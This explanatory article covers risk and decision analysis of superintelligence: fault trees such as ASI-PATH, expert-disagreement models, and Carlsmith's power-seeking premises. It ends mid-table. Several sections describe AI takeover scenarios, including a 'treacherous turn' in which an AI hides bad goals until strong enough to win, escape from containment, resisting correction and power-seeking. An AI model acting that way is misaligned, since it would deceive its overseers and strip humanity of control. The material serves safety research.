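# Risk analysis and decision analysis of superintelligence: methods, results and limits

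## Basic concepts: risk, probability and decisions about superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Nobody has built such a system. Risk analysis estimates how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do. Decision analysis combines these estimates with the decision-maker's values to compare possible courses of action. Since about 2010, a small number of researchers, including philosophers, economists and risk analysts, have applied both methods to superintelligence. They ask whether humanity should build it, and if so when and how, given that it might eliminate most disease or cause human extinction.

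Discussions of superintelligence usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), of an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition leaves open how the system works and whether it has experiences, but it does require breadth. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi, outplay every human, but only at board games, so they are at most narrow superintelligences.

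### The promise, the danger and the choice

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that a superintelligence with goals compatible with ours could speed up medicine enough to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He contrasts this with the 170,000 people who now die every day. He adds that the superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

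The danger comes from the same power. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the argument that a superintelligent system might have preferences that conflict with human existence, or might not care about it, and would be able to prevail in either case. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, borrow an illustration from Steve Omohundro: a machine whose only objective is to win a chess game keeps acquiring resources for that purpose, including humanity's, without malice but regardless of the harm to people.

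Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the worlds in which AI raises living standards most are also the worlds in which it seems most likely to threaten survival. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be so powerful should therefore lower their estimates of both the benefit and the risk, and an analysis that combines a modest risk with an enormous benefit, or the reverse, needs a justification. *Why They Disagree* (2025) identifies 20 optimistic and 16 pessimistic chains of reasoning about whether advanced AI would protect humanity or replace it, but these counts have no bearing on how probable any of the outcomes is.

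Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity, and they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that forgoing superintelligence is not safe either, since everyone now alive would still die and other technologies would go on threatening civilisation. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient must decide whether to have a risky operation now, have it later when surgeons may be better, or never have it. The comparison is imperfect because a patient chooses for himself, while whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everybody, and Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have reason to want it launched earlier than the young and healthy do.

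"Launch" here means the full deployment of a superintelligent system. Bostrom treats it as a single event to keep the model simple, though he concedes that the real process may be gradual. A development pathway is a course developers or governments could take towards or away from launch, such as racing, pausing before deployment or a long ban. Among more specific government policies, Barrett and Baum list regulation of research, covert action against dangerous projects, and funding for safety work. Each of these can fail. Risky research may move to countries that don't regulate it, sabotage may make a project's leaders more determined, and safety work may take longer than building superintelligence.

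### Risk as three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the standard definition of risk in engineering. To describe a risk, an analyst answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x) of the scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the set of all triplets. For superintelligence, the damage of most interest is catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe global disaster.

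Many textbooks, including TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, also define risk more simply as probability multiplied by damage. Kaplan and Garrick consider this misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people and the certain death of a thousand both come to 1,000 expected deaths, but few people would treat them as equivalent. The difference is even greater when the possible outcome is extinction, because nobody would be left to recover or learn from the mistake.

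Critics of reactor studies objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick reply by adding a category, "other", for everything nobody has thought of. The analyst gives it a probability, using as evidence the fact that nothing of the kind has happened in all the years of reactor operation so far. They also point out that the lists for the alternatives to a reactor are incomplete too, so the objection alone is no reason to choose one over another. This second reply applies well to superintelligence, since a long ban would have unforeseen consequences too. The first reply works poorly there because superintelligence has no operating record, so the probability of "other" has to come almost wholly from judgement.

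### Probability without a track record

People use "probability" to mean two things. One is a frequency, such as how often a turbine fails per year of running or what share of ten thousand coin tosses come up heads. The other is a degree of belief, a number for how confident someone is that a statement is true. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives a mission to Mars as an example of the second kind. The mission flies only once, so there is no series of trials to count, but the engineers still need to state how confident they are that it will succeed.

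A 10% probability that launching a superintelligence ends in catastrophe expresses a degree of confidence, because there are no past launches from which to calculate a frequency. Kaplan and Garrick explain such a number using a lottery basket that holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone who assigns a 10% probability is exactly as confident of the catastrophe as of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or less while blindfolded.

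Does this make the number a mere opinion? Kaplan thinks not. He holds that evidence should dictate a degree of belief through Bayes' theorem, which gives the confidence in a hypothesis A after learning evidence E:

p(A given E) = p(A) × p(E given A) / p(E)

Two people with the same total information would then have to arrive at the same figure. But their figures also depend on p(A), the confidence each held beforehand. Suppose that a safe system always passes a certain safety test, a dangerous one passes half the time, and a new system passes. Someone who began at a 10% probability of danger should move to about 5%, and someone who began at 80% should move to about 67%. Both have reasoned correctly, but their estimates still differ widely. In reactor engineering, thousands of hours of component data would gradually bring such estimates closer. There is little evidence about superintelligence,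 so the estimates depend mostly on the starting probabilities.

### Expected value, utility and risk aversion

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a patient will live 4 more years without an operation. With it, he has a 60% chance of dying during surgery and a 40% chance of living 16 more years. The operation's expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 years. This is more than 4, so a patient who cares only about expected years should have the operation. The same is true whenever the risk of death is below 75%.

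Plenty of people would refuse at those odds, and they need not be confused. The next four years may simply matter more to them than years 13 to 16. Economists express this with a utility function, which converts an amount c (of money, consumption or years) into a measure of how much it is worth to the person. The most common one is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = log c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ (gamma) measures risk aversion, which is how fast the value of further consumption or further years of life falls as one has more of them. At γ = 0 every year counts the same, as in a plain expected-value calculation. At γ = 0.5 utility grows with the square root of the years, so 16 years are worth twice as much as 4 rather than four times as much, and the patient should accept the operation only if the risk of death is below 50%. If the risk is 60%, he should therefore accept at γ = 0 but refuse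 at γ = 0.5.

| Risk aversion γ | Highest risk of death worth accepting, for 16 years instead of 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.26 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 13% |

Bostrom uses 0.26, which he describes as typical of the empirical research in health economics.

At γ = 1 the formula fails for choices of this sort, because the logarithm of zero years is minus infinity and the patient would have to refuse any operation, however safe. Jones avoids a related difficulty by setting the utility of death at zero and adding a constant to the utility of being alive, large enough to make life worth having. If γ is above 1, utility can't exceed that constant, even with infinite consumption. Values of γ from different studies may not be comparable, because c can stand for different things. Jones applies γ to yearly consumption and Bostrom applies it to quality-adjusted years of life, so the same person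 can consistently have a γ of 2 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

The models also describe continuing danger with a hazard rate, the probability per year of dying, or of a disaster, given survival so far. If the hazard is a constant m, the chance of still being alive after t years is e^(−mt), and adding up those chances over all future years gives a life expectancy of 1/m years. A hazard of 2.5% a year therefore means 40 expected years. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year. If medicine could hold everybody at that rate permanently, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, the figure Bostrom uses. A minority of very long lives raises this average, and half of the people would die within about 990 years.

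A small annual risk accumulates over time. Jones considers a 1% annual risk of extinction, which gives about a 33% chance of extinction within 40 years.

### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

The toss of a fair coin is unpredictable because of chance, and studying the coin will not help anyone call the next toss. With a bent coin, the person tossing it also does not know how often it lands heads, but could find out from a few hundred tosses. Risk analysts call uncertainty from chance aleatory and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Kaplan and Garrick separate the two by drawing a probability curve over the unknown frequency, which shows both the best estimate and how far to trust it.

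Much of the uncertainty about superintelligence comes from lack of knowledge. Whether a particular system would act against its makers, for example, may depend largely on how they built it. Research that could answer such questions beforehand is valuable, and decision analysts can quantify that value. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from resolving an uncertainty before making it. Barrett and Baum note that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of a research programme.

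The discussion so far assumes that the parties at least share a model with some unknown quantities in it, which is often untrue. Under deep uncertainty, they do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) places catastrophic AI risk close to this condition, because experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers used in them. A wider probability curve is a poor remedy when people disagree about what the curve should describe, and analysts have developed separate methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty.

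### From a risk estimate to a decision

Even if everyone agreed that launching a superintelligence next year carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, they could not decide whether to launch it from that number alone. Kaplan and Garrick make the stronger claim that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and only if they cannot get the same benefits more safely.

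Risk analysis ends with the 5% estimate. Decision analysis also needs what Barrett and Baum call options and objectives. The options must include doing nothing and should also include relinquishment, the decision not to develop superintelligence at all.

The objectives are harder to set because they depend on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now, most of whom would die during a fifty-year delay, before any benefit arrived. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future, and it favors accepting a fifty-year delay for even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction. Improving the 5% estimate would not settle this disagreement. Economists also disagree widely about the monetary value of preventing extinction, and Barrett and Baum found published figures ranging from $600 trillion to infinity.

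They try to avoid this problem by using cost-effectiveness analysis, in which the analyst fixes the objective, here avoiding catastrophe, and looks for the least costly way to achieve it. On that basis, they suggest that safety research might do better than relinquishment. This only partly avoids the problem because, as they acknowledge, one cost of relinquishment is the loss of everything good that superintelligence might have brought. The analyst must still estimate what those benefits are worth to calculate that cost.

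### Where the methods came from

The model for this kind of work is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The United States had about 50 commercial reactors of the relevant type, which had run for a total of about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. The team therefore had to estimate the risk of an accident that had never happened in these reactors. It used fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted outcome back through AND and OR gates to the events that could cause it. Engineers had records for many of the basic components, such as pumps and valves, and could use them to estimate the probability of a meltdown.

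The team estimated that, with 100 plants in operation, an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in five billion a year. It allowed that its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. It declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable because it thought a broader segment of society should decide that.

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, Thomas Wellock recounts how a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible" and objected to a summary that played down the uncertainty. The Commission disavowed the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, in 1979, and involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as important contributors to the risk of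 a meltdown. Regulators then returned to the method, using it less to prove reactors safe than to find their weaknesses. This history suggests treating the headline probability in any study of this kind with some caution, and giving more weight to the list of things that could go wrong.

Decision analysis developed separately, in business schools and in work on public policy. By the time researchers turned to superintelligence, it had its own textbooks, such as Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which is about choices in which several aims conflict.

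The first attempts to apply these tools to superintelligence were small. In 2009 Anna Salamon made a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the value of research, and during the 2010s Barrett and Baum built fault trees for a superintelligence catastrophe instead of a meltdown. Barrett and Baum wrote in 2017 that such applications were still few. The tools are hard to transfer because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, classical methods assume that engineers can name most of the ways a system might fail. Engineers cannot do this for a general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment.

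## Fault trees and influence diagrams of a superintelligence catastrophe

A fault tree can show what would have to go wrong for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe, even without a list of component failures. Barrett and Baum (2017) built one, called ASI-PATH, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The reactor engineers had worked down to pumps and valves, but Barrett and Baum stop at much broader events, such as a failure to contain the system. They also add choices that might make those events less likely, which turns parts of the tree into an influence diagram.

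### How the gates work

In a fault tree, logic gates connect the unwanted outcome, called the top event, to the layers of events below it. At an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen. At an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough. A NOT gate reverses a condition, so a tree can include the absence of something, such as a working alarm.

Each gate has its own rule for combining probabilities:

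- AND: p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)
- OR: p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B)
- NOT: p(not A) = 1 − p(A)

The subtraction in the OR rule avoids double-counting cases in which both events happen. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened would not change the probability of the other. In that case p(B given A) equals p(B), and the AND rule becomes p(A) × p(B). For several independent events, the easiest way to apply the OR rule is to subtract the probability that none of them happens from 1.

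Suppose a main pump fails 10% of the time and its backup fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 2% of the time and at least one fails 28% of the time. But if the pumps share a power cable, which engineers call a common cause, a broken cable stops both, and the chance of losing both may be far above 2%.

An event tree runs forward from a starting point to the possible outcomes, the opposite direction from a fault tree. Barrett and Baum's chapter on risk management gives a simple example with two branches, one in which superintelligence is possible (probability p) and one in which it is impossible (probability 1 − p). Another example has a branch for every year from 2015 to 2100 in which a decisive intellectual breakthrough might occur. Event trees suit questions of timing, whereas a plain fault tree does not record which event came first. Timing matters here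 because Barrett and Baum think of the risk as a race in which safety measures have to arrive before superintelligence does.

### The layers of ASI-PATH

ASI-PATH covers one kind of catastrophe, which begins when people build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own software or hardware. The seed AI produces more and more intelligent successors, a process called takeoff, until one or more of them are superintelligent. A superintelligence then gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum leave open what counts as a catastrophe, except that they assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not one in itself.

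The top event occurs only if a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and its actions are unsafe. An AND gate joins these two conditions, and each depends on three further conditions, also joined by an AND gate.

A superintelligence can gain a decisive advantage only if takeoff is possible, somebody builds a seed AI, and containment fails. Some researchers doubt that takeoff is possible. Containment here means anything that prevents the advantage, whether by limiting the system's self-improvement or by restricting what it can do afterwards.

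The AI's actions will be unsafe only if human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. It might make its own goals safe if sufficiently intelligent minds tend to become cooperative. Bostrom thinks nothing could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive advantage.

The top event requires all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents it. Barrett and Baum divide three of the six further. A seed AI might be a new design, a software copy of a whole human brain, or something else. The brain copy requires three successive steps (scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model), so preventing any of them would prevent a seed AI of that kind.

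Barrett and Baum's description of the containment branch contains a slip. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the measures for containing a finished superintelligence fail, but they restate this with an *and* in the next sentence. If each safeguard fails half the time, independently of the other, the chance that containment fails is 75% with an OR gate and 25% with an AND gate. The AND gate fits their definition better, because a superintelligence that took off but remained confined would not have gained the decisive advantage.

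Barrett and Baum are unsure which gate to use in the branch on safe goals. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable as the system improves itself, openness to correction during takeoff, and a catch-all for other measures. An AND gate is right if any one measure would be enough, because the built-in protection then fails only if all four fail. An OR gate is right if all four are needed, because a single failure then defeats the protection. They label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is about 6% with the AND gate and 94% with the OR gate. Knowing which gate is correct therefore matters more than any plausible refinement of the four individual probabilities.

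### Where people could intervene

Barrett and Baum include five interventions as decision nodes, with arrows to the events each could influence.

Review boards would assess research projects and stop or redirect the dangerous ones. In the influence diagram, arrows run from review boards to every type of seed AI and to the event that developers create a superintelligence without any containment. A board might have more influence over a large dedicated project than over an AI that emerged from existing networks, and it could miss secret or foreign projects.

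Safety research affects whether attempts to give the AI safe goals succeed. Barrett and Baum consider three approaches: proving before launch that the goals will stay safe, training the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, and any other approach. Each can fail for five reasons: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, programmers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 30 bottom events. Research may help with some of these much more than others. For example, once takeoff has begun, there may be no time to correct a bad theory.

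Human enhancement, for instance through brain-computer interfaces, might let people keep up with a slow takeoff. The diagram has no arrow from enhancement to a fast takeoff, which would be over too soon for people to keep up. Barrett and Baum warn that the technology may arrive too late to help and that enhanced humans might build an unsafe superintelligence.

The other two interventions make it harder for a superintelligence to escape. Confinement means restrictions built into the system, such as allowing it only to answer questions. Enforcement means that other AIs prevent it from gaining the advantage, which they would have to be both able and motivated to do.

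The gates help in comparing these options. Under an AND gate with independent conditions, halving any one probability halves the result, so the best target is the condition that is cheapest to halve. Under an OR gate with independent failures, halving the probability of the most likely failure reduces the result most. If one failure has a probability of 50% and the other 10%, the probability of at least one is 55%. Halving the larger probability reduces this to about 33%, but halving the smaller one reduces it only to about 53%. The tree does not include what the interventions cost, so it cannot identify the best one by itself.

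### An example with numbers

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities in ASI-PATH and treat each condition as either true or false. They explain that many of the quantities are highly uncertain and that estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research than one paper allowed. They still wanted someone to estimate them carefully, because only a quantified tree can show how much an intervention reduces the risk.

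The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works. The "overall" column gives a probability for each of the six conditions, and multiplying them gives a 6.5% chance of catastrophe.

| Condition | Overall | If developers rush | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is possible | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Somebody builds a seed AI | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Containment fails | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
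| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nothing deters it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Product** | **6.5%** | **19.1%** | **1.2%** |

Now suppose there is an even chance that developers rush, perhaps because several companies are competing. Rushing makes it more likely that somebody builds a seed AI, that containment fails and that the work on safe goals fails, but the average probability of each condition is the same as before. The chance of catastrophe is 19.1% if developers rush and 1.2% if they don't, which averages to 10.1%. Assuming independence therefore made the earlier answer more than a third too low.

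A stronger common cause makes the error larger. If the same three probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 with haste and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 without it, their averages stay the same, but the chance of catastrophe is 14.6%, more than twice the original answer.

Multiplying the averages can also overstate the risk. Barrett and Baum note that an early seed AI might take off more slowly, making it easier to contain, but that its early arrival would leave less time to work out how to give it safe goals. Early development would then lower the probability that containment fails while raising the probability that the AI's goals are unsafe.

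An analyst can avoid the problem by estimating each probability assuming that the earlier conditions hold, as the full AND rule requires, but people find this hard to do consistently. The analyst can instead add haste to the diagram as a separate event, with arrows to everything it affects. This would also draw attention to slowing the race, an intervention missing from the five that reduces three of the six probabilities in the example.

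### Bostrom and Goertzel in the same tree

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) put numbers into the tree to compare the views of Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's arguments. They matched each of three disagreements between the two with one of the six conditions.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether humans would notice that an AI had bad values. Bostrom expects a "treacherous turn", in which the AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel thinks that keeping up this deception would be too hard for an AI less intelligent than its makers, and that it would give itself away early. Baum and colleagues call this a "sordid stumble". If Goertzel is right, developers get more warning and containment is less likely to fail.

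Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom points out that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is easier to program than anything like human values. Goertzel, drawing on Kaj Sotala, accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but doubts that they are extraordinarily hard, since AIs keep getting better at learning complicated things.

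The remaining disagreement is about whether an AI with bad values would keep them. Bostrom expects it to protect them, because changing its goals would make it less likely to achieve its present ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, though he concedes that humans might find some versions of these values abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues chose all the probabilities themselves, aiming to represent what each man's arguments implied. They also chose how much weight to give each side.

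| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to make its goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Probability of catastrophe** | **0.51** | **0.10** | |

They set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience, so their results assume that somebody has built a seed AI, that takeoff is possible and that deterrence is ruled out. The probability of catastrophe is then about 0.25 with their own weights and about 0.26 with equal weights. They think 0.25 is probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, because it is far from certain that anybody will build a seed AI. They also warn that both men could be wrong and that allowing for other views could move the probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

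The comparison is more useful for locating the disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel. Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's. Containment accounts for a factor of only 1.2, compared with 2.25 for human failure to make the AI's goals safe and 1.9 for the AI's own failure to do so. Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn a weight of only 0.1, partly because the AIs of 2017 could recognise faces but could not maintain a web of lies. A reader who thinks this evidence is out of date can reverse the weights on containment, but this raises the total only from 0.25 to 0.29. Reversing the weights on whether an AI would improve its own values lowers the total to 0.15. By these numbers, whether superintelligent minds converge on good values matters more than whether they deceive people early on, although this is partly because Baum and colleagues gave the two men such similar estimates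 for containment.

Averaging also brings back the problem of common causes. With equal weights, Baum and colleagues average the two opinions on each condition and then multiply the averages, which gives 0.26. Averaging the two final totals instead gives about 0.31. The first method treats each disagreement as independent, so Bostrom's being right about deception would not make him any more or less likely to be right about values. The second method assumes that one of the two men is right about every condition. The truth is probably somewhere between these assumptions.

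Baum and colleagues used the tree to examine how strictly to confine an AI. Bostrom has favoured physically isolating the scientists on a single international project, while Goertzel thinks an AI is less likely to go wrong if it interacts with many people. Strict confinement makes containment less likely to fail, but it could keep the AI from learning human values. Baum and colleagues did not estimate the size of either effect.

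Their probabilities nevertheless suggest why the two men might disagree. Suppose strict confinement cuts the chance of containment failure by 40%. On Goertzel's numbers, that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The chance that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe starts at 0.4, and confinement lowers the overall risk unless it raises this second chance to 0.67 or more. On Bostrom's numbers, the second chance is already 0.9 and can't rise above 1, so confinement lowers the overall risk however badly it affects what the AI learns.

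### A larger network

A tree with six main conditions leaves out much of what experts argue about. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report of a project to map the debate about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, describes a much larger model. The model builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements.

The model starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. It then covers the technologies that might lead to high-level machine intelligence, how quickly capabilities might improve, and whether machine learning could produce systems with an optimisation process of their own. Other parts cover the effect of safety research and how things could go wrong. The team built the model in Analytica, a program for quantitative decision models, as a network in which one hypothesis can influence many others. An analyst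 can therefore enter a common cause once and draw arrows to everything it affects.

The drawback is that a bigger network needs many more probabilities, including those for how each event depends on the events that influence it. A yes-or-no event with five yes-or-no influences can need 32 of them. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team was still asking readers what kind of expert questioning would be useful and how to proceed. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* recounts that the team did include a smaller quantitative model, Joseph Carlsmith's chain of premises about power-seeking AI, in a software demonstration. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a later project that aims to automate turning written arguments into networks of this kind. That could save months of labour, but a faithful model would reproduce any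 flaws in the argument.

### What the trees are good for, and what they miss

Splitting a hard question into smaller ones should help only if people can answer the smaller ones better. Jakub Krys, who works on detailed risk models for AI, heard the objection that cybersecurity experts would give a better estimate if analysts asked them directly for the total risk. He replied that, in his team's experience, experts do better with narrow questions. He treated whether analysts can reliably combine the narrow answers into a total as a separate question, and the example of haste shows how they can fail.

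Trees are more dependable for showing people what they disagree about, though some disagreements do not fit into them. *Why They Disagree* compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses the idea that AI could destroy humanity. It traces the difference in their forecasts to two root disagreements, over whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content and whether the story of an AI escaping is internally coherent. Neither disagreement has a node in ASI-PATH, and someone who thinks the story is incoherent would have no reason to supply probabilities for its parts.

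The biggest omission from ASI-PATH is a catastrophe that arrives by a route outside the tree. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), which itself multiplies seven conditional probabilities, warns that such models mislead if they leave out parallel routes to the same outcome. Barrett and Baum include catch-all events such as "other seed AI" in the lower layers, but none directly under the top event. ASI-PATH also excludes a route that appears in the simpler tree in their chapter, in which people build a superintelligence directly, without a self-improving seed AI.

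ASI-PATH also excludes gradual loss of control. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, part of the MTAIR work, separates takeovers from cases in which many AI systems slowly gain influence and none ever has a decisive advantage. Such a case can't reach ASI-PATH's top event, even if it ends in catastrophe. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that researchers use "loss of control" both for a sudden breakout from a developer's laboratory and for a gradual disempowerment of humanity. A yes-or-no top event doesn't suit the gradual kind well, since it may not happen on any particular day. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead divides loss of control into degrees. The mildest, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm but fall short of the threshold US agencies use for a national-level event.

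Fault trees can't easily represent feedback because they run in one direction, from causes to the top event, and have no loops. For example, a near miss might lead governments to impose stricter containment, while a successful safety method might encourage developers to build more powerful systems sooner. Analysts can represent these effects by repeating the tree for each year and letting one year's events change the next year's probabilities, but the model soon becomes much larger.

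The risk also depends on the number of projects. If ten projects each launch a superintelligence, and each launch independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. But the first superintelligence might restrain the rest. Baum and colleagues leave the case of several superintelligences to future research.

### Turning the tree round

The trees also leave out the benefits of superintelligence. Barrett and Baum say in a footnote that ASI-PATH can be adapted to model safe outcomes by changing "ASI actions are unsafe" to "ASI actions are safe", and that much of the lower part of the tree would stay similar.

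The logic works because a superintelligence's actions are unsafe only if three conditions all hold, so they are safe if any one of them fails. A condition fails if humans make the AI's goals safe, the AI does so itself, or something deters it. With the invented "overall" probabilities, and assuming independence again, the chance of unsafe actions is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 32%, which leaves about a 68% chance of safe actions. A superintelligence gains a decisive advantage in 20% of cases, so the tree gives a 13.5% chance of a safe superintelligence with that advantage and a 6.5% chance of catastrophe.

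But "safe" here means only that the superintelligence does not cause a catastrophe. One that wanted to destroy humanity but was deterred would count as safe, even if it brought no benefits. So would one that permanently took all important decisions out of human hands, because losing control is assumed not to be catastrophic in itself. A confined superintelligence that answered medical questions might save millions of lives without ever gaining a decisive advantage, so it would fall in the remaining 80% of cases, along with the worlds in which nobody builds a seed AI.

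The inverted tree therefore gives the probability of avoiding one kind of disaster. To cover good outcomes, an analyst would need a new top event, such as the end of most disease, and new conditions under it, including whether people would get access to the treatments.

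## Estimates made by multiplying the premises of an argument

A simpler way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is to write the argument that it will happen as a chain of premises, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and estimated a probability of about 5% that AI systems pursuing power for themselves will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

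### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power over humans would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They need not be superintelligent, since they might excel at only some tasks.

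| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the premises above hold | Probability that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
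| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5 is therefore the chance that AI will disempower humanity in a world where AI systems have already done about as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas, not the overall chance of disempowerment. Using conditional probabilities avoids the error in the fault-tree example with hasty developers.

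Carlsmith gives premise 3 only 40% because a system has to be safe only in the situations it actually encounters, and because he expects testing to reveal many problems before deployment. If premise 3 is true, dangerous systems exist and people are tempted to use them, so he gives premise 4 a higher probability, 65%. He doesn't go higher partly because smaller accidents would probably have warned people by then.

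He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so an event can qualify without killing anyone. He treats permanent loss of control as almost always an existential catastrophe, whereas Barrett and Baum assumed that it is not one by itself.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the individual premises. He had never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also invited readers to substitute their own numbers. For example, a reader who is certain APS systems will be feasible by 2070 but otherwise agrees with him gets 7.9%.

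### Four ways to survive

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They discuss four ways, and a difficulty for each:

- **Technical plateau:** Scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI. But a great deal of talent and money is going into the attempt, and AI systems may help to improve their successors.
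- **Cultural plateau:** Humanity bans the research. The whole world would have to agree, although each country would gain by carrying on.
- **Alignment:** Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. But they may compete with people for resources, and they may resist human plans to control them.
- **Oversight:** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. This would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, including the periods when new abilities outrun the existing safety methods.

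The last difficulty is severe because Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a period of a few thousand years. A risk of 0.1% a year compounds to 63% over a thousand years.

They compare the calculation to tossing up to four biased coins. If any coin lands heads, humanity survives, and if all four land tails, it is destroyed. "Destroyed" here covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not the mere loss of political control. The probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier ways of surviving have failed. They work through several imaginary characters:

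| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
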